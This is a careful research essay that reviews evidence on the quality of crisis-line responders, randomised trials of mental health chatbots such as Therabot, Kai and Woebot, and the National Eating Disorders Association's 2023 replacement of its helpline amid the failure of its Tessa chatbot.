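Gould and colleagues interviewed 437 suicidal callers, who rated their responder on twelve behaviours, each from "not at all" to "a lot". The team grouped the behaviours into scales for connection, joint problem-solving and safety work. The table gives the odds ratio for each step up a scale. A figure below 1 means the outcome was less likely among callers who rated the responder more highly.

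| Scale | What the responder did | Suicidal thoughts since the call | Call stopped them "a lot" | Call helped "a lot" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connection | Was welcoming, explored feelings, empathised, took time to listen, did not seem distracted | 0.76 | 1.64 | 2.09 |
| Joint problem-solving | Helped with the problem, treated the caller as a partner, empowered them | 0.87 | 1.48 | 1.73 |
| Safety work | Explored suicidal thoughts, understood the level of risk, found ways to stay safe, discussed reasons for living | 0.87 | 1.45 | 1.55 |

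Connection has the strongest association with outcomes per step in the table, but the steps are not the same size across scales. So few callers gave low marks that the team merged the bottom levels of each scale, leaving four levels for connection and eight for each of the others. Going from the lowest level to the highest therefore takes three steps for connection and seven for problem-solving. If every step counts equally, that multiplies the odds of "helped a lot" by about 9 for connection and about 46 for problem-solving. The odds of suicidal thoughts since the call fall by about 56% and 62%, respectively. These rough calculations give no reason to rank warmth above practical help. The scales also overlap heavily, since callers who gave high marks for problem-solving tended to give them for safety work too.

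The ratings also can't show the effect of a poor conversation, because the study mostly compares very good responders with good ones. The lowest level for connection includes every caller who gave 12 points or fewer out of 15, and a caller could reach 12 by choosing "a lot" for four of the five behaviours.

Callers' memories of what a responder did are weak evidence of what helped, partly because a good outcome can make them remember the whole call more favourably. Callers also differ from one another. Those who trust others easily and have friends to turn to may be more likely to find a responder kind and less likely to become suicidal again, whatever the responder did. Comparing callers' ratings with an independent rater's scores of the same calls would help, but the study had no such scores. Still, the monitoring study, the trial and the interviews have different weaknesses, and all suggest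 that working with the caller on something concrete, such as a problem, a reason to live or a plan, is part of what helps. The evidence for empathy is weaker because the only randomised trial didn't change how empathetic responders were.

### What responders left out

Mishara's raters also found that in 723 of the 1,431 calls (50.5%), nobody asked the caller about suicide. They judged that 15.6% of calls fell below minimum standards, for instance because the responder lacked empathy or respect or made poor contact at the start. In four calls, the responder told the caller to go ahead and kill himself. In two other cases, the research team started an emergency rescue because the caller was at imminent risk and the responder had not started one.

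Not asking about suicide isn't always a serious lapse, since many people call about something else, but many responders also failed to follow up when suicide did come up. *Establishing Standards for the Assessment of Suicide Risk Among Callers* (Joiner, Kalafat and colleagues, 2007) reports on 474 callers who were asked about suicidal thoughts or mentioned them unprompted. In 46% of these calls the responder asked nothing about means, such as pills or a gun. Responders knew that 159 callers were considering suicide and had chosen a method, but asked only 30 of them whether they had already begun an attempt. They asked only 104 callers about earlier attempts, although a past attempt is one of the clearest warning signs. These omissions fell short of the procedures that the centres' own directors had set.

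The 2007 study by Kalafat, Gould and colleagues suggests that responders can miss suicidal thoughts through such omissions. Of the callers classed as not suicidal whom the team reached again, 52 (6.5%) said they had been having suicidal thoughts when they called, and 27 of them said they had told the responder.

The most urgent calls came from people already attempting suicide, and responders often handled them badly. Mishara's team listened to 33 such calls. Responders were known to have sent emergency services in six, and in eight others the caller had a change of mind. In the remaining 19, the raters observed nothing that reduced the danger, though some of those callers may have got help after hanging up without the raters knowing.

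Joiner and colleagues cite earlier research that found similar failures among mental health professionals and family doctors. Many people seem to find it hard to ask a stranger directly about suicide and then to keep asking. In response to the findings about crisis lines, the Lifeline introduced its first network-wide standards for assessing risk in 2007. The safety assessment that 988 responders use today is still based on those standards.

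### Whether it has improved

By 2012 the results for attempts in progress looked much better. Of the 491 calls in the 2016 paper by Gould and colleagues, 99 involved an attempt in progress. Responders sent emergency services in 76 of these, and in another ten they reduced the risk enough to make this unnecessary. In only two did the responder report taking none of the steps listed on the form. But responders filled in these forms themselves, and only for callers they had already recognised as being at imminent risk. The figures therefore leave out attempts that responders missed because they never asked, while Mishara's include missed cases.

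In the spring and summer of 2014, raters again listened to calls, this time 241 calls to ten centres in California (Ramchand, Jaycox and colleagues, *Characteristics and Proximal Outcomes of Calls Made to Suicide Crisis Hotlines*, 2016). *Suicide Prevention Hotlines in California*, a report by RAND, the research organisation that ran the evaluation, adds that most responders established good rapport. Responders at centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at other centres. They asked about past attempts in only 27%, compared with 10% elsewhere. If these centres are typical, responders in the national network had become better at asking about current suicidal thoughts but still often left out the other questions.

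The Californian centres also differed in the share of callers whose distress fell during the call, which ranged from 28% to 64% and averaged 43%. Much of this spread could be chance rather than a difference in quality, because the raters heard only about 24 calls per centre. If every centre had a true rate of 43%, samples that small would still typically range from about 28% to 58%. The share of callers at risk of suicide varied much more, from 3% to 57%, so some responders had far more practice with suicidal callers than others.

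*Comparing models of helper behavior to actual practice in telephone crisis intervention* (Mishara, Chagnon and colleagues, 2007) is better evidence that centres differ in quality, since it covered around 100 crisis calls per centre. It concluded that both the kind of help and its quality varied greatly between centres. This matters because callers generally don't choose which centre or responder they get.

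These figures all predate 988 and come from phone calls, so they can't show how often responders on text lines make the same mistakes. The rule that 988 responders ask everyone about suicide may have made them ask more often, but it doesn't guarantee that they will, since Mishara's centres had rules too. Training still varied widely after the launch. A 2023 survey of 988 responders by CrisisCrowd found that some centres exposed trainees to dozens of real calls or chats, while responders elsewhere trained for two weeks or less without hearing a real crisis call.

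988 centres also draw complaints for actions that follow their policies. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024), a report by a peer-run hotline for transgender people, argues that the network's practices compromise callers' safety, privacy and autonomy. It is an advocacy document and can't show how often callers come to harm. A call that a rater scores as correct may still have felt like a betrayal to the caller, for example if it ended with police at the door.

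### Volunteers and paid staff

Most of the evidence does not support some callers' doubts about whether volunteers can do this work. Several men in *I Called When I Was at My Lowest*, a study of Australian men's experiences of helplines, questioned the skills or qualifications of the people who answered.

In *Comparison of the Effects of Telephone Suicide Prevention Help*, Mishara, Daigle and colleagues (2016) used the 1,431 American calls to compare centres that had only volunteers, only paid professionals, or both. The volunteer centres assessed risk more often, showed more empathy and respect, and had better outcomes. The team thought of this comparison after collecting the data, and the centres may also have differed in their callers, training or management. In Quebec, where paid staff did not need advanced degrees, the team found no significant difference in outcomes between 90 volunteers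 and 39 paid staff.

Experience mattered more in Quebec. Callers' suicidal urgency rose during 5.4% of calls taken by responders with over 140 hours of call experience, compared with 12.2% of calls taken by those with less. Callers were also more likely to keep to a safety agreement made with an experienced responder (50.1% against 31.1%). Practice may explain this, but people who are bad at the work may also quit early.

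The 2016 paper by Gould and colleagues reports poorer results for volunteers than for paid staff on calls from people at imminent risk, where mistakes matter most. Volunteers secured the caller's agreement to at least one safety step in 59.2% of these calls, compared with 80.9% for paid staff. Volunteers were also more likely to act without the caller's consent, for instance by sending the police (42.7% against 23.7%).

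The gap between volunteers and staff may be partly due to hours, since volunteers usually work fewer. Each additional four hours a week that a responder spent answering calls was associated with about 8% higher odds of gaining the caller's cooperation. The team tested hours and volunteer status separately, so it could not tell how much of the gap came from each. Having a clinical licence or a higher degree made no detectable difference.

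Together, the studies suggest that practice matters more than pay or qualifications. This is a problem for volunteer services, because volunteers leave. A Crisis Text Line volunteer who completes the promised 200 hours and then stops will have spent 70% of that time below the 140-hour Quebec threshold. That threshold may not apply to text, but a person who contacts a volunteer line is quite likely to reach someone who is still learning.

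### The standard for a substitute

A chatbot could improve on what some callers get now without matching an ideal responder. In the monitoring studies, responders asked about suicide in about half of calls in 2003 and 2004, and in about three-quarters at the network's Californian centres a decade later. Designers could make a chatbot ask every time, whatever the hour and however many similar conversations it had already had, so it could easily do better than the average responder on that step.

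Asking about risk is only part of the job, though. In the ASIST trial, some responders helped callers more than their colleagues did without asking more risk questions. A chatbot could outscore humans on a checklist of questions and still leave people feeling no better, so a fair test would have to measure how callers changed as well as what the chatbot said. It would also need to use ordinary contacts, including people who are drunk, silent or hostile, because the human failure rates come from calls like these. Centres also vary in quality, so a chatbot that did better than the responders at a weak centre could still do worse than those at a good one.

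The rarest failures are the hardest to compare. Responders told callers to go ahead with suicide in four of 1,431 calls, or 0.28%, but with so few cases the true rate could have been from about 0.1% to 0.7%. If a chatbot made no such mistake in 1,000 test conversations, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, so the test would not show that it was safer than the responders of 2003.

Even if a chatbot made such mistakes as often as human responders do, they would be distributed differently. A caller who reaches a callous responder can ring back and will probably get somebody else. If a chatbot handles a certain kind of caller badly, a second attempt may well go just as badly, and so may every similar conversation across the service until someone notices the fault. The service can then correct it everywhere at once, whereas a crisis line has to retrain its responders one by one.

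## What trials of mental health chatbots have shown

Few trials of mental health chatbots have tested one as a crisis responder. Participants usually signed up in advance, had mild or moderate symptoms, and used the chatbot on and off for several weeks. In several trials, their symptoms improved more than those of people on a waiting list. Only a few researchers have compared a chatbot with human help, and they often excluded people who were acutely suicidal.

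Many of the results come from two questionnaires that cover the past two weeks. The PHQ-9 measures depression from 0 to 27, and the GAD-7 measures anxiety from 0 to 21. Higher scores mean worse symptoms, and researchers often treat 10 as the clinical threshold. Trials also report effect sizes. An effect size is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. With an effect size of 0.3, the average person in the better group does better than about 62% of the other group.

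### Chatbots compared with no chatbot

An early trial tested Woebot, a scripted chatbot that teaches cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), in which people learn to notice and change unhelpful thoughts and habits. In *Delivering Cognitive Behavior Therapy to Young Adults With Symptoms of Depression*, Fitzpatrick, Darcy and Vierhile (2017) recruited 70 people aged 18 to 28 through a university social media site. Some used Woebot for two weeks, and the rest got a self-help e-book. Depression fell more in the Woebot group (effect size 0.44), according to the review *Digital Conversational Agents for the Mental Health of Treatment-Seeking Youth*. The researchers came from Stanford and Woebot Labs, the company behind the chatbot.

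Researchers at Dartmouth College developed Therabot, a generative chatbot. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *NEJM AI*, 2025) tested it with 210 adults recruited through online advertisements. The participants had major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. One group used Therabot for four weeks with daily prompts and could keep using it for another four, while the other group was on a waiting list. Symptoms fell significantly more with Therabot in all three conditions, at both four and eight weeks. Users sent an average of 260 messages and spent just over six hours on the app. They rated their working relationship with it about as highly as outpatients rate theirs with a therapist.

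Therabot users' depressive symptoms fell by 51% on average, their anxiety by 31% and their eating concerns by 19%, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). These are before-and-after changes, so they include any improvement that would have happened without the chatbot. The comparison with the waiting list accounts for that improvement, but it can't show whether Therabot did better than another use of the same six hours. Heinz and colleagues call for trials against an active alternative and against in-person therapy of the same length.

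The registry record, reproduced in Veeva's *Chatbot for Depression, Anxiety and Eating Disorders*, excludes people "currently being treated for active suicidality", bipolar disorder or active psychosis. Read literally, this would admit someone who was suicidal but not being treated for it. Nearly three-quarters of the participants were getting no other treatment, according to Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), and some expressed suicidal thoughts to the chatbot.

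Hepburn reports in *The Generative AI Therapy Chatbot Will See You Now* that a separate model scanned users' conversations with Therabot for signs of crisis. When it detected one, a button began flashing that connected the user to 988, Crisis Text Line or 911, and a staff member called or texted the user to assess the danger. Therabot kept talking in the meantime, even if the user ignored the button and the calls or texts. Nicholas Jacobson, who led its development, told Hepburn that he would rather people stayed with something they were already willing to use. The model sometimes raised false alarms, for instance when someone mentioned death but had no intention of acting.

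In the 210-person trial of Therabot, staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts. They also contacted users 13 times to correct an inappropriate reply, such as medical advice. If about half of the participants had access to Therabot, staff made about one safety intervention for every seven users, though one person may account for several. Corrections were rare relative to the number of messages. If 100 users sent 260 messages each, staff corrected about one reply for every 2,000 messages.

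The trial therefore tested a chatbot backed by a crisis team, and its results may not hold for the chatbot alone. The researchers caution that generative chatbots without clinician oversight can become dangerous to people in crisis. Jacobson also says that "there is no replacement for in-person care". He argues for chatbots because providers are scarce. The United States has about 1,600 people with depression or anxiety for every available provider.

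A much larger and longer trial in Mexico studied 1,964 women with mild to severe psychological distress (Angelucci, Fábregas and Vazquez, 2026, *The Well-Being Effects of Digital Mental Health Care*). The women had low to medium incomes, according to the trial's registry entry, *Digital Mental Health Care* (Angelucci, Fabregas and Vazquez, 2025). Over six months, access to an AI-powered app improved mental health by 0.3 standard deviations, with no evidence of harm. The women also slept better and missed less work. Most used the app much less after the first month, but the benefits lasted, which Angelucci and her co-authors attribute to habits the women had picked up from it.

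Women given the app were also more likely to seek traditional psychotherapy, but this explained less than half of the improvement. The Mexican trial is better evidence than Ueda's survey on whether AI draws people away from human help, because it assigned the app at random, while the survey relied on respondents' memory. However, the result covers only one app, and it concerns visits to therapists, not calls to crisis lines.

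### The Hong Kong hotline trial

The trial closest in form to contacting a crisis line ran in Hong Kong from October 2022 to March 2023. Chen, Lam and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of an AI Chatbot With a Nurse Hotline*, recruited 124 parents through two networks of school principals and randomly assigned 62 to write to a chatbot and 62 to use a hotline staffed by nurses. Participants filled in the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 before the contact and again straight after it, or later if they needed reminders.

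| Average score | Chatbot, before | Chatbot, after | Hotline, before | Hotline, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depression (PHQ-9) | 5.13 | 3.68 | 5.46 | 4.76 |
| Anxiety (GAD-7) | 4.74 | 3.40 | 4.37 | 4.05 |

Scores fell in both groups, but only the falls in the chatbot group were statistically significant. That does not show that the chatbot worked better, because the right test compares the two groups directly. After adjustment for starting scores, chatbot users ended 0.90 points lower than hotline users on the PHQ-9, a depression scale. The standard error was 0.67, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.2 to +0.4. For anxiety, the difference was −0.85, with an interval from about −2.1 to +0.4. Both intervals include zero, so neither difference was statistically significant.

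Chen and colleagues conclude that the chatbot was as effective as the hotline, but a small trial can miss a real difference. To show equivalence, researchers choose in advance the largest difference they would consider trivial, then check that the whole interval falls within that margin. This trial had no such margin. A margin of three points would have contained the interval for depression, but three points is a lot when the average participant started at about five.

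Several features of the trial make its figures hard to trust. Taken at face value, the interval is consistent with the chatbot being up to two points better than the nurses and at most slightly worse.

All 62 people in the chatbot group completed the second questionnaire, compared with 41 of the 62 in the hotline group. The analysis left out the other 21, whose outcomes are unknown. If their depression scores fell by an average of 2.9 points, including them would make the average fall the same in both groups, but if their scores didn't change, it would increase the chatbot's lead. The groups also started out less alike than their averages suggest. In the chatbot group, 47% scored above 4 for depression, compared with 34% of the hotline users who completed the trial, so more of the chatbot users had room to improve.

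A questionnaire about the past two weeks is also a poor measure of the immediate effect of a single conversation. People may give lower scores because they feel calmer, even though the two weeks they are describing have barely changed.

It is also unclear how much emotional support either service provided. The chatbot drew on regularly updated information about COVID-19 vaccination, government rules and health care procedures. A parent might well feel less anxious after a clear answer about vaccines, but a suicidal caller needs a different kind of help. The developers also built a version to help health professionals handle inquiries, so the nurses may have had AI assistance too.

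The trial shows that parents with few symptoms would use such a chatbot and report feeling somewhat better afterwards. They were about as satisfied with it as with the nurses (16.1 against 17.4 out of 30). None of the parents had called because they were in crisis, and staff telephoned anyone whose mental health seemed at risk. Chen and colleagues recommend chatbots as a complement to specialised services, not a substitute.

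### Chatbots compared with human therapy

A far larger comparison with human help appeared in *JAMA Network Open* in April 2026. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, randomly assigned 995 distressed university students in Israel to 12 weeks with a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. By the end, anxiety had improved by 2.17 points more on the GAD-7 with Kai than with group therapy (95% confidence interval 1.67 to 2.67), and Kai's advantage over the waiting list was nearly the same. Depression also improved by about two points more with Kai than on the waiting list, but symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ between the groups.

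Kai's lead over group therapy is less impressive given the scores in a second paper from the same team, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026). It appears to describe the same trial, though it counts 977 students. Average anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 with Kai but rose from 7.5 to 8.7 in group therapy, just as it did on the waiting list. More than half of the gap between Kai and group therapy therefore came from the therapy groups getting worse. Because this therapy was no better than the waiting list for anxiety, a chatbot could beat it without being as good as effective human help. Group therapy did reduce depression compared with waiting. Kai reduced it by only 0.65 points more, a difference that did not meet the paper's threshold for significance.

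The therapy also differed from a crisis call in how much attention each person got. A clinical psychologist led 12 weekly 90-minute sessions for groups of about 20 students. If the students had shared the time equally, each would have had four or five minutes a week to talk. Students who used Kai spent an average of 82 minutes a week with it, whenever they wanted. A person who calls a crisis line has the responder's full attention, unless the responder is handling several chats at once.

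Shoshani and colleagues excluded students with acute suicidality or psychosis and those already in psychotherapy or on psychiatric medication. Software screened students' exchanges with Kai for signs of acute distress, and licensed clinicians reviewed flagged conversations and could contact the student. According to a university release on EurekAlert!, Kai has a human support team on duty at all hours, and the researchers do not regard AI as a substitute for human treatment.

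No serious adverse events occurred, and distress increased temporarily in four students using Kai and five in group therapy, according to ReachMD's *Conversational AI Agent Eases Psychiatric Symptoms In Randomized Trial* (2026). With 336 people in the Kai group, the true rate of serious events could still be almost 1%, and the researchers had screened the students for safety.

Shoshani is chief psychologist at the company that makes Kai, according to ConsultantLive's *Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*. The team also registered the trial a month after it began collecting data. Both facts are further reasons for some caution, although an independent assistant carried out the random assignment and the analysts did not know which group was which.

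Lonelier students gained more from Kai, which is the most interesting result for warmlines, since their callers often ring because they are lonely. The loneliest students spent about twice as long using Kai each week as the least lonely (124 minutes compared with 61), and their anxiety fell more. It is unclear whether using Kai made them less lonely in the rest of their lives. According to the second paper, strong attachment to a chatbot could discourage people from seeking human company.

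*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller trial in China, with a less favourable result for AI. The trial divided 90 anxious young adults equally between a chatbot, human counsellors and no treatment. The treated groups had two one-hour text sessions a week for four weeks. The counsellors were psychology or psychiatry undergraduates who had three months of training from the research team and were supervised by an experienced therapist. They were close in age to the participants, but the design did not require them to share experiences of anxiety, so they were not peer supporters in the sense used for warmlines.

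Participants in both treated groups believed they were writing to an AI. Anxiety fell by 3.6 points with the student counsellors and 1.9 points with the chatbot, whose users stopped improving after the second week. Neither group did significantly better than the untreated group when the analysis included everyone. The student counsellors' group did when the team left out the three people who had dropped out, but this result is fragile because it depends on excluding those three, and 30 people per group was too few to settle the matter.

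The participants' own ratings differed more clearly. On a scale from 15 to 75, those with a human counsellor rated the benefit at 63.7 on average, compared with 54.0 for the chatbot. The higher ratings probably reflect what the students wrote. They can't have come from knowing that a person was there, because everyone thought the counsellor was an AI. In interviews, participants described the chatbot as formulaic and poor at recognising subtle emotions, though they liked its convenience and privacy.

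This chatbot ran on GPT-3.5-Turbo, which newer models have far surpassed, so the trial is weak evidence about what AI can do now. The humans were also at a disadvantage because they were students and had learned to imitate an AI's style. The researchers monitored every chatbot conversation and excluded anyone with a recent suicide attempt, a current major depressive episode or a history of diagnosed mental illness.

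*Digital Conversational Agents* reports that in an earlier trial, four weeks of Woebot reduced depression about as well as a clinician-led CBT group. The review calls the result "noninferior", which should mean that Woebot was not worse by more than a set margin, but it gives no effect size and notes that the trial reported no significance testing.

### What the trials add up to

Pooling trials can make up for small samples, but only if the trials are similar enough. *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 14 randomised trials with 6,314 participants, from searches that ended in March 2025. The average effect size was 0.30, with a confidence interval from 0.004 to 0.59, which only just excludes zero. The prediction interval, the range in which the true effect of a similar trial in a new setting would probably lie, ran from −0.85,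 a large harm, to 1.67, a very large benefit. The average is therefore almost useless for predicting what a particular chatbot would do in a particular service.

One reason for the spread is that the trials had little in common. They include the Hong Kong pilot, a trial of speaking practice on an English course in China, and one in which ChatGPT helped to explain knee surgery to patients. All of them measured anxiety, but a nervous language student and a person who wants to die need different conversations. In *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) similarly criticise earlier reviews for often combining different age groups, types of chatbot and comparison groups.

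Zhang and colleagues also found that chatbots built mainly for social interaction did better than those built for particular tasks. This result would be encouraging for the kind of open conversation that helplines offer, but with so few trials the difference could easily have another cause.

The pooled analysis also understates how much humans contributed, because trials described as "self-guided" in the literature can still have people ready to step in. Zhang and colleagues recorded human assistance only if a person introduced participants to the chatbot or guided them while they used it. By this rule the Hong Kong trial had none, even though staff telephoned participants who seemed at risk.

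Trials have focused on mild to moderate depression and anxiety and often exclude people with severe, overlapping or high-risk conditions, according to *When can AI psychotherapy be considered comparable to human psychotherapy?* Trials with people who are more unwell can be hard to complete. Researchers in Japan tested a chatbot called emol with young people on psychiatric waiting lists but ended the trial early. One reviewer quoted in *Authors’ Response to Peer Reviews* credits their report with identifying obstacles to keeping adolescents engaged.

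### Studies with suicidal people

There is much less evidence for people who are suicidal. Elbarbary, Alfudoul and colleagues (2026), in *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, reviewed 11 studies of chatbots in suicide care, published between 2021 and 2025. Several tested chatbots on written cases or questions rather than with people at risk. Only one was a completed randomised trial. For another, of a chatbot called SIMON, the plan had been published but no results.

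The completed trial was a pilot of Jaspr Health, a chatbot built for suicidal patients in hospital emergency departments. Patients who used it received significantly more evidence-based care. This is useful because people can spend a long time in an emergency department without much attention to the reason they came. But the result mainly concerns the care patients received, and a pilot is too small to show an effect on later suicide attempts. The patients were also already in a hospital with staff nearby, so Jaspr Health added to a human service rather than replacing it.

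The other main piece of evidence is a survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot. Three per cent, or about 30 people, said Replika had halted their suicidal thoughts. Some advocates of chatbots could reasonably find this striking, since Replika's makers did not design it for crises. Critics might contrast it with interviews by Gould and colleagues, in which 88% of callers said the Lifeline had stopped them from killing themselves.

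The two percentages can't be compared. Everyone in the Lifeline interviews had been suicidal when they called, while the 3% is a share of all the Replika users surveyed, including those who had never had a suicidal thought. If a tenth of the students had been suicidal while using Replika, for example, the figure among them would have been about 30%. Like the caller interviews, the survey relies on people's guesses about what they would otherwise have done. Elbarbary and colleagues rated the survey at high risk of bias. A survey of current users would also miss people who stopped using the chatbot because it had made them feel worse.

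### Two bodies of evidence

The table sets the main chatbot trials beside the most informative studies of crisis lines.

| Study | Population | Severity at the start | Compared with | When measured | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Therabot | 210 adults | Depression, anxiety or eating disorder risk; people in treatment for active suicidality excluded | Waiting list | 4 and 8 weeks | Symptoms fell more with the chatbot |
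| Hong Kong pilot | 124 parents | Few symptoms | Nurse hotline | Soon after the contact | No clear difference |
| Kai | 995 students in Israel | Mild on average; acute suicidality excluded | Group therapy and a waiting list | 12 weeks, and 3 months later | Anxiety lower with the chatbot |
| Chatbot and student counsellors | 90 young adults in China | Mild to severe anxiety; recent suicide attempts excluded | Human counsellors and no treatment | 2 and 4 weeks | Neither clearly better than no treatment |
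| Mexican app | 1,964 women | Mild to severe distress | No access to the app | Over 6 months | Mental health better by 0.3 standard deviations |
| ASIST training trial | 1,507 calls to American crisis centres | Included suicidal callers | Centres still waiting for the training | During the call | Callers to trained responders more likely to seem less suicidal |
| Lifeline interviews | 437 callers | All suicidal; just over half had attempted before | Nobody | About 2 weeks after the call | Nearly 98% said the call helped |
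| Launch of 988 | Americans aged 15 to 34 | Whole population | Forecast from earlier trends | First 30 months | 11% fewer suicides than projected |

The chatbot trials have a stronger design than studies of crisis lines in one respect. Researchers randomly assigned people to use the chatbot, and several trials included a group that got nothing, which no study of a crisis line has done. It would therefore be wrong to describe human crisis lines as proven and chatbots as untested. Researchers have tested chatbots fairly well as self-help but hardly at all in an emergency.

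A good result on a depression questionnaire can't fill that gap. Only one of the nine questions on the PHQ-9 concerns thoughts of death or self-harm, and it contributes at most three of the 27 points. Someone's score could fall by half because they were sleeping, eating and concentrating better, even if they still thought about suicide every day. A good crisis call can also help a person get through the night safely but leave them just as depressed weeks later, when a questionnaire would show no benefit from the call.

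The studies of crisis lines also don't show how a chatbot would have done with the same callers. The Lifeline interviews, for instance, included no comparison group of people who had written to a chatbot at the same point in a crisis. The callers' approval ratings also can't be compared with Therabot's average satisfaction score of 5.3 out of 7, because Therabot's users were rating a month of self-help, while the callers were remembering a suicidal crisis.

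Trial participants are also easier to reach if something goes wrong. They give researchers their contact details, so Therabot's staff could call them. Many people who contact a crisis line stay anonymous, and someone who opens a general-purpose chatbot at home usually has no team monitoring the conversation. Even a trial with seriously ill participants would therefore provide little evidence about unsupervised use.

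A direct comparison of a chatbot with human responders could be done with about 385 callers in each group. Distress fell during 43% of calls in the Californian monitoring study, and if a chatbot did equally well, a trial of that size would have an 80% chance of ruling out that it was ten percentage points worse. A busy line receives that many contacts in a day or two, although detecting a difference in suicide attempts or deaths would require far more people. Safety is the harder problem, because researchers could hardly leave suicidal callers alone with a chatbot. Responders would have to watch and be ready to take over, so the trial would again be testing a chatbot with human backup.

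## The eating disorders helpline that was closed in favour of a chatbot

No chatbot in these trials replaced an existing helpline. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), a large US nonprofit, nearly replaced its helpline with one in 2023. It dismissed its helpline staff and told volunteers that it would rely more on a chatbot called Tessa. But Tessa gave weight-loss advice, and NEDA took it offline two days before the helpline closed. Tessa had done well in a randomised trial, though with different people and for a different purpose.

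### An overloaded helpline

NEDA had run the helpline for more than 20 years, by phone, web chat and text. Nearly 70,000 people used it in 2022, according to WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*. The number may have been lower, because the programme description in Cause IQ's *Program areas at National Eating Disorders Association* refers to "over 69,000 requests", and some people came back several times. NEDA had five or six paid helpline staff and, by its own count, between 90 and 165 volunteers at any time. Morris (2023) puts the number of volunteers at roughly 200 in *National Eating Disorder Association replaces human helpline staff with an AI chatbot*.

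Abbie Harper, one of the paid staff, describes the work in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023). She and her colleagues trained and supervised the volunteers, monitored every emergency and took over conversations when necessary. Contacts had risen by 107% since the start of the pandemic, and those involving suicide, self-harm or child protection had nearly tripled.

NEDA regarded the helpline as an information and referral service, not a crisis line, and said its volunteers had no crisis training. People in crisis contacted it anyway. One volunteer told WHYY about a suicidal girl who said she was 11 and whose parents had just told her they didn't believe in eating disorders. The helpline could not respond immediately to 46% of first contacts, and replies to messages could take 6 to 11 days.

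### The union vote and the dismissals

In 2022 the helpline staff asked managers for more colleagues, continuing training and chances of promotion, but not for higher pay. They then asked NEDA to recognise a union, and when it refused they petitioned for an election. They won by four votes to none on 17 March 2023, according to *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), a case record from the National Labor Relations Board, which oversees union elections. The board certified the result on 27 March, and four days later NEDA told the staff it was eliminating their jobs.

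Harper called the closure "union busting, plain and simple", but NEDA denied that the union had anything to do with it. Its managers cited long waits, rising demand and the danger of leaving suicidal people to untrained volunteers. They also told volunteers in an email that NEDA now had a legal duty to report matters such as suicidality and child abuse, which increased its risk and its insurance premiums. Liz Thompson, the chief executive, said the board had been reviewing the helpline for three years, according to The Wall Street Journal's *A Chatbot Was Designed to Help Prevent Eating Disorders* (2023).

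The timing supports Harper's account, but the waits were real and gave NEDA a reason to act with or without a union. Both accounts could be partly true, since an organisation that already wanted to close a service might move faster once its staff had organised. Both sides agreed that the helpline was overstretched. The staff wanted NEDA to hire and train more people, but it may not have had the money.

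No official finding settles the question. The union filed a charge on 3 April over the dismissals and NEDA's alleged refusal to bargain, but the NLRB's *NEDA* (2023) shows that the board approved the charge's withdrawal on 31 May. The record gives no reason, and parties withdraw charges for many reasons, including settlements.

### Whether Tessa was meant as a replacement

NEDA said Tessa was never meant to replace the helpline. In VentureBeat's *Eating disorder response chatbot taken offline following accusations of harm* (2023), Thompson says "a chatbot, even a highly intuitive program, cannot replace human interaction". Tessa had been on NEDA's website since February 2022 and had run alongside the helpline for more than a year, which supports NEDA's claim.

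NEDA's statements to staff and volunteers in March are harder to reconcile with this. In a recording obtained by NPR, the board chair told staff that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa, the AI-assisted technology, expected around June 1". In an email to volunteers, Thompson described the changes "from the Helpline to Tessa and our expanded website" as an evolution. NEDA also invited volunteers to stay on and test the chatbot. On 7 June, Thompson said that NEDA had made two separate decisions and had caused confusion when it tried to announce them, according to Michigan Public's *An eating disorders chatbot offered dieting advice, raising fears about AI* (2023).

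NEDA probably never expected Tessa to do everything the helpline did, but it planned to offer the chatbot to people who could no longer reach a human there. That difference would have mattered little to someone who came to the website looking for a person to talk to.

### What the trial tested

Tessa was a scripted chatbot that delivered a course called Body Positive to women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes a course with an introduction and eight conversations, on topics such as media images, exercise and bingeing. Tessa started the conversations in a fixed order and encouraged users to complete two a week. An earlier online version had worked better when a human moderator encouraged the users, but moderators were too expensive to provide on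 a large scale. The team hoped a chatbot could supply some of that encouragement.

The trial, *Effectiveness of a chatbot for eating disorders prevention* (2021), randomly assigned 700 women at high risk to the chatbot or a waiting list and followed them for six months. The chatbot group had 352 women and the waiting list had 348, according to The Hospitalist (2022).

| Outcome | At 3 months | At 6 months |
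|---|---|---|
| Concern about weight and shape | Fell more with Tessa (effect size 0.20) | Fell more with Tessa (0.19) |
| Belief in thinness as an ideal | No difference | No difference |
| Overall eating disorder symptoms | Fell more with Tessa (0.29) | No significant difference |
| Depression and anxiety | No difference | No difference |
| Odds of remaining free of an eating disorder | 2.37 times as high with Tessa | 2.13 times as high with Tessa |

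The effect on concern about weight and shape was small, but the result in the last row is more impressive. If, hypothetically, 80 of every 100 women on the waiting list had remained free of an eating disorder at six months, an odds ratio of 2.13 would mean that about 90 of every 100 Tessa users had too.

These are good results for a cheap programme that needs no staff to hold the conversations. But the study compared its users with people on a waiting list, not with helpline callers, and Evelyn Attia, a Columbia University psychiatrist who advised NEDA on research, told The Hospitalist that the study's design was very preliminary.

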